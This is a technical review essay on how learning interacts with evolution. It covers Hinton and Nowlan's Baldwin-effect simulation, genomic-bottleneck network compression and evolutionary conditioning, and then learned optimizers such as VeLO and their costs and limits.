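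According to Le, Baldwin didn't think learned behaviour had to become innate. He expected selection to favour more flexibility where the young can copy their elders, and he thought human instincts had broken up to allow social learning. So learning could help evolution find a useful behaviour that never becomes an instinct.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

The idea had little influence on computer science until Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested it on a deliberately extreme problem. An organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right.

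Twenty genes control the connections, one each. A gene can have a correct allele (version), a wrong allele or a learnable allele, which leaves the connection to a switch that the organism sets during its life. The simulation works as follows:

1. It creates 1,000 organisms at random. On average, 25% of their alleles are correct, 25% are wrong and 50% are learnable.
2. Each organism gets up to 1,000 learning trials. In each trial, it sets all its switches at random. If the whole network is right, it recognises this and stops.
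3. The simulation chooses pairs of parents, favouring organisms with higher fitness.
4. Each child gets a mixture of its parents' original alleles. It doesn't inherit any switch settings, and there are no mutations.

If an organism finds the right network on trial $g$, its fitness is:

$$f = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1{,}000}\right)$$

An organism that never finds the network has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 correct alleles has a fitness of 20. Success on trial 100 gives 18.1, and success on trial 900 gives 2.9.

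Hinton and Nowlan found that the learners solved the problem with far fewer organisms than blind search would need. The same search without learning never solved it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong alleles disappear from the simulation by about generation 20, after roughly 20,000 organisms.

### Why learning helps in this simulation

With only correct and wrong alleles, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible genotypes, so a random genotype has about a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. Selection can't help until the correct genotype appears, because all the others have the same fitness.

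Learnable alleles make the target much larger. An organism has a chance of success as long as none of its 20 alleles is wrong, and the probability of that is:

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.0032$$

This is about 0.3%, or three organisms in the first thousand. They still have to guess their switch settings. With $Q$ learnable alleles, each trial succeeds with probability $1/2^Q$, so the chance of at least one success in 1,000 trials is:

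$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^Q}\right)^{1{,}000}$$

This probability is 62% with 10 learnable alleles and 11% with 13. Belew (1990) calculates in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* that about two organisms in the first generation should succeed, and reports that his simulations agreed. His calculation assumes 10 learnable alleles, the average for the whole population. But organisms without wrong alleles average about 13, which reduces the expected number of successes to roughly 0.6. Under either estimate, a population should produce a successful learner within a few generations.

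Belew also explains why progress is slow at first. A successful learner usually mates with an organism that has wrong alleles, and their children usually fail. Once two successful learners mate, none of their children can inherit a wrong allele. Success then spreads through the population within a few generations.

Learning helps here because it lets selection reward a genotype that is only partly right. Houghton shows that grouping organisms can do the same. His simulation, which has no learnable alleles, puts 1,024 organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has the correct allele. Groups that fail are reshuffled, up to 20 times. The average number of correct alleles rises quickly from 6 to 16, then slowly towards 20.

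Houghton presents this as an extension of Hinton and Nowlan's argument and thinks cooperation and learning could work together. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) supports his proposal with a different kind of simulation, based on cellular automata (rows of cells that update by fixed rules).

### Whether instinct replaces learning

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, correct alleles don't fully replace the learnable ones. Belew's population settled at about 70% correct and 30% learnable alleles, and hardly changed over 500 generations. Houghton gives about 55% correct and 45% learnable.

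Learnable alleles persist because the last few reduce fitness very little. An organism with five of them needs 32 trials on average and has a fitness of about 19.4, while one with four needs 16 trials and has a fitness of about 19.7. This advantage is only 1.6%, so chance can easily determine which allele spreads. Without mutation, a correct allele that disappears from the population can't return.

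Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, therefore argue that Hinton and Nowlan showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. Showing that a learned behaviour becomes innate would also require the learnable alleles to disappear. Fontanari and Santos ran the same simulation many times, stopping each run when every organism had the fully correct genotype or when this had become impossible.

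With learning, the correct genotype took over in 16.7% of runs. Without learning, the estimated probability of this happening is about 9 in 100 million. So learned behaviour can become fully innate in this model, although it usually doesn't.

However, this comparison makes learning look more useful than it is, because the populations without learning also started with half their alleles learnable, and those alleles were useless to them. If a population without learning starts instead with equal numbers of correct and wrong alleles, the correct genotype has about a 14% chance of taking over, according to a formula that Fontanari and Santos fitted to their results. They say a correct genotype would normally spread once it appeared, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had expected mating to break it up.

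Learning also doesn't produce the innate version quickly. When the correct genotype did take over, it did so after 2,026 generations on average, or about two million organisms. Blind search would try about one million genotypes on average before finding the right one. Learning does greatly shorten the time until most organisms can acquire the behaviour.

Fontanari and Santos found that easy learning makes an innate solution less likely to evolve. With 20 genes, the best limit on learning trials for evolving one is about 256, well below the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan used. With more trials, a learner's fitness gets so close to that of an organism born with the answer that selection barely favours the innate solution. But selection between individuals favours a higher limit, because an organism that can make more guesses is more likely to succeed.

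### How learning hides genetic differences

Shreesha and Levin (2022), in *Competency of the Developmental Layer Alters Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied a similar effect in a model of embryos. Each embryo is a row of 50 cells, each with a gene that holds a number from 1 to 50. An embryo is fitter if its numbers are closer to ascending order. In "hardwired" embryos, the cells stay in the order they inherit. In the others, a cell can swap places with its neighbour if this improves the order, up to a fixed number of swaps per embryo. Offspring inherit the order from before the swaps.

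Embryos with the most swaps reached maximum fitness in under 100 generations, while hardwired ones took well over 1,000. But when embryos could make 100 swaps, their genes stopped improving after about 35 generations. By then, the cells could correct most of the remaining errors, so selection could no longer favor embryos with better genes.

Shreesha and Levin then added a gene that set how many swaps were allowed, up to 400. The allowed number settled at around 250 to 300, and this gene changed more often than any of the genes that set the initial order. The fitness that embryos would have had without swapping stayed just above 80% of the maximum. Within about ten generations, it had almost no correlation with their fitness after swapping, so selection was now acting mainly on the cells' ability to correct errors.

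This result depends on swaps not reducing fitness in the embryo model. Once the cells can fix everything, better genes bring no benefit. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, every extra trial reduces fitness slightly, so there is always some selection pressure to replace learnable alleles. The embryo cells' error-correcting ability is also very limited, because Shreesha and Levin wrote the sorting rule themselves and evolution could only change how often cells used it.

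Animals do pay for learning. Several of the ten trade-offs that Turney lists between learning and instinct are costs of this kind:

- An animal is vulnerable until it has finished learning, for example if it has to learn to defend itself.
- Learning takes energy, and experiments can be dangerous. It is safer to avoid snakes by instinct than to find out which ones bite.
- An unlucky animal may never have the experience it needs.
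- Animals learn to satisfy immediate goals, such as eating sweet and fatty food, which may not increase their fitness.

The drawbacks of learning favour instinct in a stable environment, but the benefits may outweigh them when the environment changes faster than genes can. Turney concludes that learning can speed up evolution in some circumstances and slow it down in others.

The amount of learning also affects how quickly neural networks evolve. Ron Keesing and David Stork evolved the starting weights of networks that learned to recognise digits. According to *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018), too much training slowed evolution because networks learned well from almost any starting weights, and too little slowed it because starting weights that were nearly right got too little credit. Evolution improved the starting weights faster when the amount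 of training varied at random, so that networks that needed a lot of training sometimes didn't get enough.

### Tests with neural networks

Fernando and colleagues at DeepMind tested the Baldwin effect on tasks that no fixed behaviour could solve. In one, a network has to match a sine wave whose height and position vary. It trains on ten points from the wave for five steps of gradient descent, and the outer loop scores it on ten other points. The next generation inherits the starting weights, not the trained ones.

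A network that couldn't learn could at best predict the average wave. After evolution, the networks produced a sine wave before any training and quickly adjusted it to fit the one they were trained on. They did about as well as MAML, a method that uses gradients to find good starting weights, though MAML needed less data in simple cases. Unlike MAML, evolution can also tune settings that have no computable gradient.

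The researchers also evolved controllers for a simulated cheetah. They compared the Baldwinian method with evolution without learning and with a Lamarckian method, in which offspring inherit trained weights.

| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at a series of gradually increasing speeds | Lamarckian | Baldwinian | No learning |
| Switch between running forwards and backwards | Baldwinian | No learning | Lamarckian |

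Trained weights were a good starting point when the next task required running only slightly faster, but a bad one when the direction reversed, and the Lamarckian cheetahs learned only to run backwards. The evidence for this second result is weak because it comes from only five evolutionary runs across the three methods.

In the Baldwinian runs on that task, evolution gave the networks useful starting tendencies and also raised their learning rates, because they still had to find out which way to run. This result is closer to Baldwin's own view than to Simpson's, in which instinct replaces learning.

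Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, report a similar result. Before training, their evolved networks did no better than other untrained networks, but they learned a small task of matching items to their attributes in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597. The search took 4,000 generations, each of which trained a population of networks, so it would be worthwhile only if many later learners used the result.

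Most research on the effect still uses very simple models. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most computational studies evolve strings of bits. It adds that letting evolution set some of a network's layers while learning sets the others doesn't by itself demonstrate the Baldwin effect. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) also criticizes the use of toy problems and tests the effect in networks that play chess.

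### Evidence from living organisms

In a classic experiment, Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some of them to develop wings without a particular vein, and he bred from those flies. After many generations, some of their descendants lacked the vein even without exposure to heat. This is good evidence that selection can turn a response to the environment into an innate trait. But the flies didn't learn anything, and Waddington chose which ones would breed, so the experiment doesn't show that learning guides evolution in the wild.

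Shreesha and Levin suggest planarian flatworms as a natural example of hidden genetic differences. Some species reproduce by splitting in two and regrowing the missing parts, so mutations in body cells pass to the next generation. Each fragment grows into a normal worm, even though the genomes of these species are very disordered and cells in the same worm can have different numbers of chromosomes.

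The proposed explanation is that the worms' cells became so good at correcting errors that selection could no longer remove bad genes. This fits the facts, but Shreesha and Levin didn't test it on worms, and it concerns regeneration rather than learning.

It is hard to test whether learning made brains easier to evolve, because nobody can observe how the same species would have evolved without it. Hinton and Nowlan say their effect matters only if useful combinations of genes would otherwise be hard to find. If each small genetic change brings some benefit, evolution can improve a trait step by step and learning adds little. Fontanari and Santos think traits that are useless until complete, like Hinton and Nowlan's network, are unlikely to exist in nature. Hinton and Nowlan reply to such doubts that evolution's success doesn't settle the matter, because learning may have made the steps small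 enough.

### What learning does to the cost of the outer search

Learning can reduce the number of outer-loop evaluations, but it makes each one take more work. Hinton and Nowlan's population needed only about 20,000 organisms to eliminate the wrong alleles, but at up to 1,000 learning trials each, that could mean 20 million trials, compared with about a million genotypes for blind search. Learning saves resources here only if a trial takes far fewer resources than producing and testing a new organism. Hinton and Nowlan reasonably assume that this is true of animals. In a computer, a trial may take as much computation as testing a new genotype.

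In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) calculate how this trade-off changes with the difficulty of the problem. The task is to turn a string of $n$ bits, divided into blocks of $k$, into all 1s. The score rises each time the search completes the next block, but within a block, each additional 1 lowers the score until the block is complete. A search that rejects any change that lowers the score therefore gets stuck at a block of 0s. Without learning, it can escape only by flipping all $k$ bits at once.

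In the Baldwinian version, a simple learner improves each string one bit at a time. The search uses the improved score but keeps the original string. If a block has only a few ones, the learner turns them into zeros, so all such strings get the same score. The search can move among them without lowering its score until it reaches one that the learner can complete. Hidden genetic differences slowed progress in the embryo model, but here they let the search escape from blocks of zeros.

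The Baldwinian search needs a number of rounds proportional to $n^2$, whatever the block length, compared with $n^{k+1}$ without learning. But each round of learning can involve many steps, and each step takes $n$ evaluations to check every possible one-bit change. If we count all these evaluations, the totals grow as follows.

| Block length | Without learning | With Baldwinian learning |
|---|---|---|
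| 2 | $n^3$ | $n^4$ |
| 3 | $n^4$ | $n^4$ |
| 4 | $n^5$ | $n^4$ |
| 6 | $n^7$ | $n^4$ |

Learning saves an enormous amount of computation when the trap is deep, but wastes it when the trap is shallow. A learner that used less computation would be worthwhile at shallower traps. Benito and colleagues also tried these methods on practical problems about networks of points, and the Baldwinian search consistently found better solutions than the search without learning. Each search got 40,000 fitness evaluations, but this excluded the learner's work, and the Baldwinian search took the longest to run.

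These results support searching for learners, as Clune and Cotra propose, when partly correct designs would be worthless without learning. They don't address Byrnes's objection that each evaluation could take months. They also give no reason to lower Cotra's evolution anchor, which already includes the computation that animals used for learning.

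## What a genome can pass on: innate knowledge or a way of learning

Evolution can produce instincts, good learners or both. Anyone who compares brains with AI needs to know whether the human genome mainly supplies knowledge or a way of learning. If it mainly supplies knowledge, a network that starts with random weights has to use compute to learn what a baby is born with. If it mainly supplies a way of learning, people might catch up with evolution by finding a good learning rule. This question is a version of an older philosophical debate between nativists, who think the mind starts with a lot of built-in structure, and empiricists, who think it gets most of its content from experience through general-purpose learning.

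### Zador's argument for innate behaviour

Zador takes a nativist view of most animals. Spiders can hunt from birth, a colt can walk within hours, and squirrels can jump between trees within months of birth. He doubts that even a clever learning algorithm could produce these abilities from so little experience, and concludes that much of the animals' behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome.

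His best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't be copying the mouse that raised them.

Innate wiring often provides a framework that learning fills in. When a young rat first explores outside its nest, its brain forms a map of the area, but the map's content depends on where the rat is. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, but they still have to learn to recognize individuals. Zador therefore thinks that animals learn so quickly because of innate structure.

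Zador's argument also gives some support to comparing the genome to a learning algorithm. Because of the genomic bottleneck, evolution can pass on only compact rules, which he expects to be useful for many purposes. For example, the brain's visual and auditory areas have similar wiring, as if evolution had reused one design for different senses. This is fairly close to Byrnes's idea of a general learning algorithm with a modest number of settings.

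Zador adds that one lungfish has a genome over 40 times as long as ours, so the human genome could have been much longer. He suggests that its limited size may be an advantage. The comparison is weak evidence, because a longer genome doesn't necessarily hold more useful information.

Most of his examples are animals that mature quickly. He calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning, so we can infer little from a spider's hunting skills about how much of an adult human's knowledge comes from the genome.

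### Compressing a network into a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through a bottleneck by using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For the handwritten-digit task, each label has 10 bits, so the genomic network has 20 inputs and one output.

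The researchers wanted a small genome $G$ that produces a network with few errors before any training. They write this goal as:

$$J = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

Here $E_0$ is the error before training, $H$ is the amount of information in the genome, and $\lambda$ sets how much its size matters. In practice, they chose a size for the genomic network and minimized the error. They repeated the following steps 500 times:

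1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Use the weights that the genomic network generates as the large network's next starting point.

The table shows how well the large network performed with generated weights and no further training. Compression is the number of parameters in the large network divided by the number in the genomic network. A network with random weights gets about 10% on both image tasks.

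| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Before training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small photographs | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to the trained level | About twice the untrained score |
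| Running as a simulated cheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | Often runs in odd ways |

BeamRider scores stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. But training only doubles the score in this game, so there was less ability to preserve than in the image tasks.

On the photographs, the generated networks started at a higher level but improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level. The genome gave them knowledge of the task but didn't make them learn faster. This is unsurprising because the researchers selected for low error before training and used a standard, hand-written learning rule throughout. They suggest that future versions could optimize the learning rule along with the wiring.

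The results on new tasks were mixed. A genome from the digit task made the network slightly slower to learn to recognise clothing, but a genome from the photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original network's weights worked equally well, but the genome contained 92 times fewer numbers.

The benefit came from the early layers, which detect general features of images. When only the first layer was transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with copied ones. Transferring only the last two layers made the network learn more slowly than it did from random weights, presumably because those layers were too specific to the original photographs.

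Compression also removed some strange movements. Ordinary networks often learned to make the simulated cheetah tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The generated networks made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the generated networks did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. Networks with copied weights took much longer because they had to unlearn their strange movements.

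These experiments treat the genome as a compressed description of weights. Cotra's genome anchor requires a program that expands a few parameters into a large model, and the genomic network is a small working example. But the anchor also assumes that having fewer parameters reduces the amount of training, and in this method it doesn't. The method trains the large network before compressing it, and 500 rounds on the photographs add up to 5,000 passes through the data.

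The method also differs from natural evolution because what the large network learns feeds directly into the next genome. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, although they think the overall effect is similar to Darwinian evolution.

### Selecting networks for how well they learn

Midler and Pan Vazquez avoided this problem by letting offspring inherit only their parents' untrained weights. In each generation, they trained every network briefly with gradient descent and then scored it. They copied the starting weights of the best three networks and added random noise. They call this evolutionary conditioning.

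One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both produced networks that balanced the pole for all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, with 100 practice episodes in each, the networks balanced it for only 5.3 steps on average, compared with 6.9 for untrained networks.

The conditioned networks had still changed. Given 10,000 random positions and speeds, they pushed the cart with a range of forces much closer to that of the successful evolved networks than to that of untrained ones. They also pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance would predict. However, the researchers didn't report whether conditioning helped a network learn to balance the pole faster.

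On the task of matching items to their attributes, conditioning made learning about ten times faster. Ordinary networks learn this task in stages, first separating plants from animals and then birds from fish. The conditioned networks separated all the categories at once.

The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026 with two public reviews. eLife assessed the study as useful but its evidence as incomplete, and found it unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones. One reviewer points out that evolutionary conditioning passes on every weight, which is implausible for a real genome. This reviewer also thinks evolution should prepare a network for a range of tasks, and asks for a comparison with networks that only alternate between brief training and random noise. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much selection contributed.

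There is a specific reason to want another comparison, with the same noise but no selection. The weights in the matching task started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.63:

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

Larger weights may make a network learn faster even if they are arranged randomly. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights their genome generated for the digit task, the network started at chance but still learned much faster than usual. Some of the tenfold improvement in the matching task could have a similar cause.

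The second reviewer thinks the method is a rediscovery of ES-MAML, which uses an evolutionary search to find starting weights that gradient descent can quickly improve. The reviewer also suggests that the search may simply have made the network represent every item differently, which would give gradient descent an easier problem.

If the result holds up, starting weights can carry an ability to learn without carrying much skill. One can therefore treat the genome as weights without assuming that it mainly holds knowledge.

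### Why the two loops fit both nativism and empiricism

Shuvaev and colleagues scored networks before training, which selected for innate skill but did not speed up learning. When Midler and Pan Vazquez scored them after training instead, the networks evolved to learn faster but had no innate skill. Natural selection acts throughout an animal's life, so it can favour both innate skill and faster learning.

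Grimmer uses this idea to argue that the two-loop picture is neutral between nativism and empiricism. In his model, a genotype $\phi$ determines both the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the learning rule $A$. A change in the genotype can therefore affect fitness $F$ in two ways, which he separates with the chain rule. In simplified form:

$$\frac{d \log F}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial \log F}{\partial \theta_0}\,\frac{d\theta_0}{d\phi} + \frac{\partial \log F}{\partial A}\,\frac{dA}{d\phi}$$

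The first term is the effect of changing where learning starts, and the second is the effect of changing how it proceeds. The environment determines which matters more.

A learner with one weight shows how this works. Suppose the ideal weight differs between generations, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. If the learner starts at $w_0$ and takes $n$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, its average loss is:

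$$(1 - 2\eta)^{2n}\left[(w_0 - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2\right]$$

If the environment never changes, $\sigma^2$ is zero and a learner that starts at $\mu$ has no loss, so it doesn't need to learn. If the environment varies, no inherited weight can remove $\sigma^2$, and only learning can reduce the loss further. A good starting weight still helps, because even the best learner makes mistakes before its first learning step.

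Grimmer gives the example of a bird species that meets different predators in each generation. Its genes might provide edge detection and a rough distinction between threats from land, water and sky, while each bird learns what its local predators look like.

Changes to the learning rule can also be nativist. Genes might protect innate knowledge by making some connections hard to alter, or guide development along a fixed path by changing the learning rate at particular ages. Grimmer counts a change as empiricist only if it helps with learning in general, and he expects such changes to evolve only where animals face several kinds of problem.

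He argues that ordinary machine learning can't test which view is right about people. Engineers start with random weights and write the update rule themselves, so they have already assumed a mostly empiricist answer. The success of neural networks therefore doesn't show that human infants start with little knowledge.

This argument is convincing, but Grimmer hasn't run any simulations. His model also puts no limit on how much information a genotype can hold, so we can't use it to determine which adaptations would fit through a genomic bottleneck.

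### Giving a network a prior for language

Language is the best-known subject of this debate, because children learn it from far fewer words than language models do. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used meta-learning to give a network some of the expectations that might help a child learn language.

They started with a Bayesian model, which gives each hypothesis an initial probability, called a prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. They used the model to generate many small artificial languages. An outer loop then adjusted a network's starting weights until the network could learn such languages from a few examples.

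The resulting network could learn formal patterns from a few examples, as a Bayesian model can. It could also learn from ordinary English text, which is usually too complicated for Bayesian models. It did better than a standard network on recursion, where phrases contain other phrases, and on priming, where one sentence makes similar ones more likely.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains why training on many tasks can have this effect. If a network with memory learns to predict data from many sources, its best strategy is to predict as a Bayesian would, with the mixture of sources as its prior. For example, suppose a network trains on coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in a row, it should give a fourth an 80% chance. A network trained only on fair coins should still give it a 50% chance.

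But that result is about networks that learn from their input while their weights stay fixed, whereas McCoy and Griffiths used MAML, which finds good starting weights for further gradient descent. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that MAML gives the network a favourable starting position but doesn't change what later training optimizes, so it doesn't create a prior in the usual sense. They also report that, unlike a real Bayesian learner, the network overfits, meaning it fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

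The dispute matters for what a genome would have to supply. A Bayesian prior keeps influencing the learner's conclusions as evidence arrives, whereas gradient descent can move a network away from good starting weights. If Well and colleagues are right, starting weights alone may not be enough for human-like language learning. A genome might also have to affect the goals that guide the brain's learning, as Byrnes thinks it does.

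### From small networks to brains

None of these networks was compressed as much as the human brain's wiring must be to fit in the genome. Accuracy on photographs fell from 89% to 56% at only 361-fold compression, far less than the human cortex would need. Larger networks might compress better, because in Shuvaev and colleagues' method, doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. But they haven't tested it on anything close to the size of a brain, and one genome has to prepare an animal for far more than one task.

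The genomic network also leaves out development. It calculates each connection from two labels, whereas a real brain grows, and activity in its early circuits can help to organize them. According to *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations*, researchers don't know exactly what form innate expectations take in the brain. These expectations may lie in the wiring or, as the paper proposes, in the rhythms with which circuits respond.

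Animals and artificial networks also get their experience differently. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* points out that most artificial networks have no body and passively receive data that people choose. Even a newborn animal affects what it sees by moving.

Grimmer proposes a more realistic test of language learning. In the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, people train language models on about 100 million words, roughly what a person might hear while growing up. He thinks this limit should apply only to the inner loop. An outer loop could first use far more data to prepare a learner, which would then have to learn an unfamiliar language within the limit.

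He estimates that one line of human ancestors heard about 730 billion words over 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day. That is more than twice the number of tokens used to train GPT-3, but the comparison overstates evolution's access to the data. GPT-3 received a correction for every token, while natural selection could act only on who survived and had children.

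## What learned optimizers cost and how far they generalize

Most of the networks in these experiments inherited starting weights and then learned by a hand-written update rule. An outer loop can also search for the update rule itself. In a learned optimizer, that rule is a small neural network that updates another network's weights. Learned optimizers give a direct test of the disagreement between Clune, who expects automated search to replace hand-designed learning algorithms, and Byrnes, who doubts that a search will invent one. Researchers can measure how much compute the search used and how well the resulting optimizer trains other networks.

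### How a learned optimizer works

SGD updates each weight using only the current gradient. Adam, another hand-written rule that developers have used widely for years, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradients are always small can still change at a reasonable speed. AdamW, a common variant, also applies weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

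A learned optimizer uses much the same information. At each training step, it takes a weight's gradient and running averages and puts them through a small network. In a standard design that Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe, the output is two numbers, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which change the weight as follows:

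$$w_t = w_{t-1} - 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001 m}$$

The same small network handles every weight, so it can train a model of any size. Its own parameters are the $g$ of the two-loop formula. Meta-training is the outer-loop training that finds good values for them:

1. Pick a task, such as classifying small images, and a model with random starting weights.
2. Train the model with the learned optimizer for a set number of steps.
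3. Score the run by the model's final loss or its average loss.
4. Adjust $g$ to improve the score, and repeat with other tasks.

The choice of score affects what the optimizer learns to do. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found that scoring the final loss produced better-trained models, but the loss sometimes stopped falling or rose partway through a run. Scoring the average loss also rewards early progress, as natural selection does in Grimmer's model.

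A learned optimizer is useful only if it works on tasks that weren't part of meta-training, because meta-training has already produced good models for the tasks that were. Meta-generalization is how well the optimizer works on new tasks, larger models and longer training runs.

### Estimating the outer gradient

To adjust $g$ by gradient descent, the outer loop needs the hypergradient. In principle, it can compute this by tracking the effect of a small change in $g$ through every step of the inner run. But each step multiplies the effect by some factor, so over a long run the hypergradient can become enormous or vanish.

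The one-weight task from the worked example shows how quickly this happens. With the loss $(w-4)^2$, each step multiplies the weight's distance from 4 by $1 - 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1.1, this factor is −1.2, and a small change in the weight grows by a factor of about 80 million over 100 steps. At 0.4, the factor is 0.2, and the same change shrinks to almost nothing. Real training runs last many thousands of steps and involve millions of weights that affect one another.

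Evolution strategies avoid following the effect through the run. They add a small random change $\varepsilon$ to the optimizer's parameters, train one model with $g + \varepsilon$ and another with $g - \varepsilon$, and compare the scores. With $P$ such pairs, and random changes whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the estimated gradient is:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \varepsilon_i\,\big[L(g+\varepsilon_i) - L(g-\varepsilon_i)\big]$$

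Suppose $g$ is a single number and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If raising $g$ by 0.1 gives a loss of 2.1 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 1.9, the estimated slope is 1, so the outer loop lowers $g$. Averaging over many nearby optimizers smooths out the extreme sensitivity of long runs. Metz and colleagues also reduce the noise by giving both models in a pair the same starting weights and training data.

However, each pair requires two complete training runs, which takes a lot of compute when the runs are long. A truncated method pauses after a short stretch, such as 50 steps, compares the two models, updates the optimizer and continues. A run of 2,000 steps then allows 40 updates instead of one. Simple truncation would favour optimizers that make quick progress but cause trouble later. Persistent evolution strategies correct for this by keeping a running total of the random changes made during a run, so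 that the updates still account for an early change's effect on later losses.

### The path to VeLO

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues revived earlier research on learned update rules in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). Their optimizer, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), outperformed general-purpose hand-designed optimizers on the tasks they trained it for, and it also worked on new tasks with a similar structure. But *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) reports that optimizers meta-trained on a single task often did badly on others, and that some switched between training a model successfully and making its loss shoot up.

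Metz and colleagues at Google tried to solve this with scale. They meta-trained their system, VeLO (short for "versatile learned optimizer"), on a very wide range of tasks.

VeLO has two levels. The lower level is a tiny network with two layers of four units, which updates individual weights. The upper level is an LSTM with 512 units, which handles a whole block of weights, such as the weights of one layer. It takes in the recent trend in the loss, the fraction of training that remains and summary statistics about the block, and generates the weights of the tiny network for that block. This lets VeLO treat different parts of a model differently without running a large network for every weight.

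VeLO used this information to develop its own learning-rate schedules. Without being programmed to, it increased its step size quickly at the start and reduced it towards the end. Step sizes for different parts of the same model could differ by up to six orders of magnitude.

The meta-training tasks included image classifiers, image generators, language models and other learned optimizers. A program varied their size, architecture, starting weights and data. It also changed how training behaved on some tasks, for example by rescaling weights or delaying gradients. Because some tasks took thousands of times longer than others, the researchers trained another network to predict each task's running time and chose quick tasks more often.

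Meta-training used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. The researchers changed the procedure several times as they went:

1. They started with the smallest tasks and ran these for about 17 days.
2. When VeLO began to do worse on their test tasks, they moved to larger ones.
3. When some test runs diverged, they returned to an earlier version of VeLO and doubled the number of tasks behind each update.
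4. When VeLO did badly on long runs, they raised the maximum length from 20,000 steps to 200,000.

People therefore acted as another outer loop around the automated one. Metz and colleagues describe this process as ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they could run it only once at full scale.

### VeLO's reported results and limits

The main test was a set of 83 tasks called VeLOdrome, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. The researchers trained each model with VeLO for 10,000 steps and measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the same loss. They tried a range of learning rates for Adam and used the best one.

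VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of NAdamW, another variant of Adam. However, VeLOdrome's tasks were similar to those in meta-training, and the comparison is in training steps instead of time.

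VeLO needs more computation per step than Adam. Metz and colleagues found that it uses about 46 times as much computation per weight as SGD. But updating the weights usually takes much less computation than calculating the gradients, so they estimated that VeLO would add only about 2% to the computation needed to train Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. In practice, the overhead ranged from almost nothing to 100%, depending on the model and the software.

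The estimate for PaLM covers only the resources needed to run VeLO, which trained large models badly. It fell behind well-tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, training was unstable and VeLO did worse than an untuned hand-written optimizer. Even a language model with 100 million parameters often diverged until the researchers added weight decay, a setting that users might have to tune.

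VeLO also did poorly on long runs. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, it did better in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000. But on runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than on shorter runs. It also worked poorly when used to continue training a model past the planned end of a run, because every run in meta-training had started from random weights.

Reinforcement learning was even further from the tasks VeLO was trained on. With one training method, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using VeLO, but less well than it did using Adam. With another method, the robot learned only to stand still using VeLO.

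### The independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers on default settings, using four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an engineering consortium. They disputed the advertised claims that VeLO needs no tuning, finds better solutions and trains faster.

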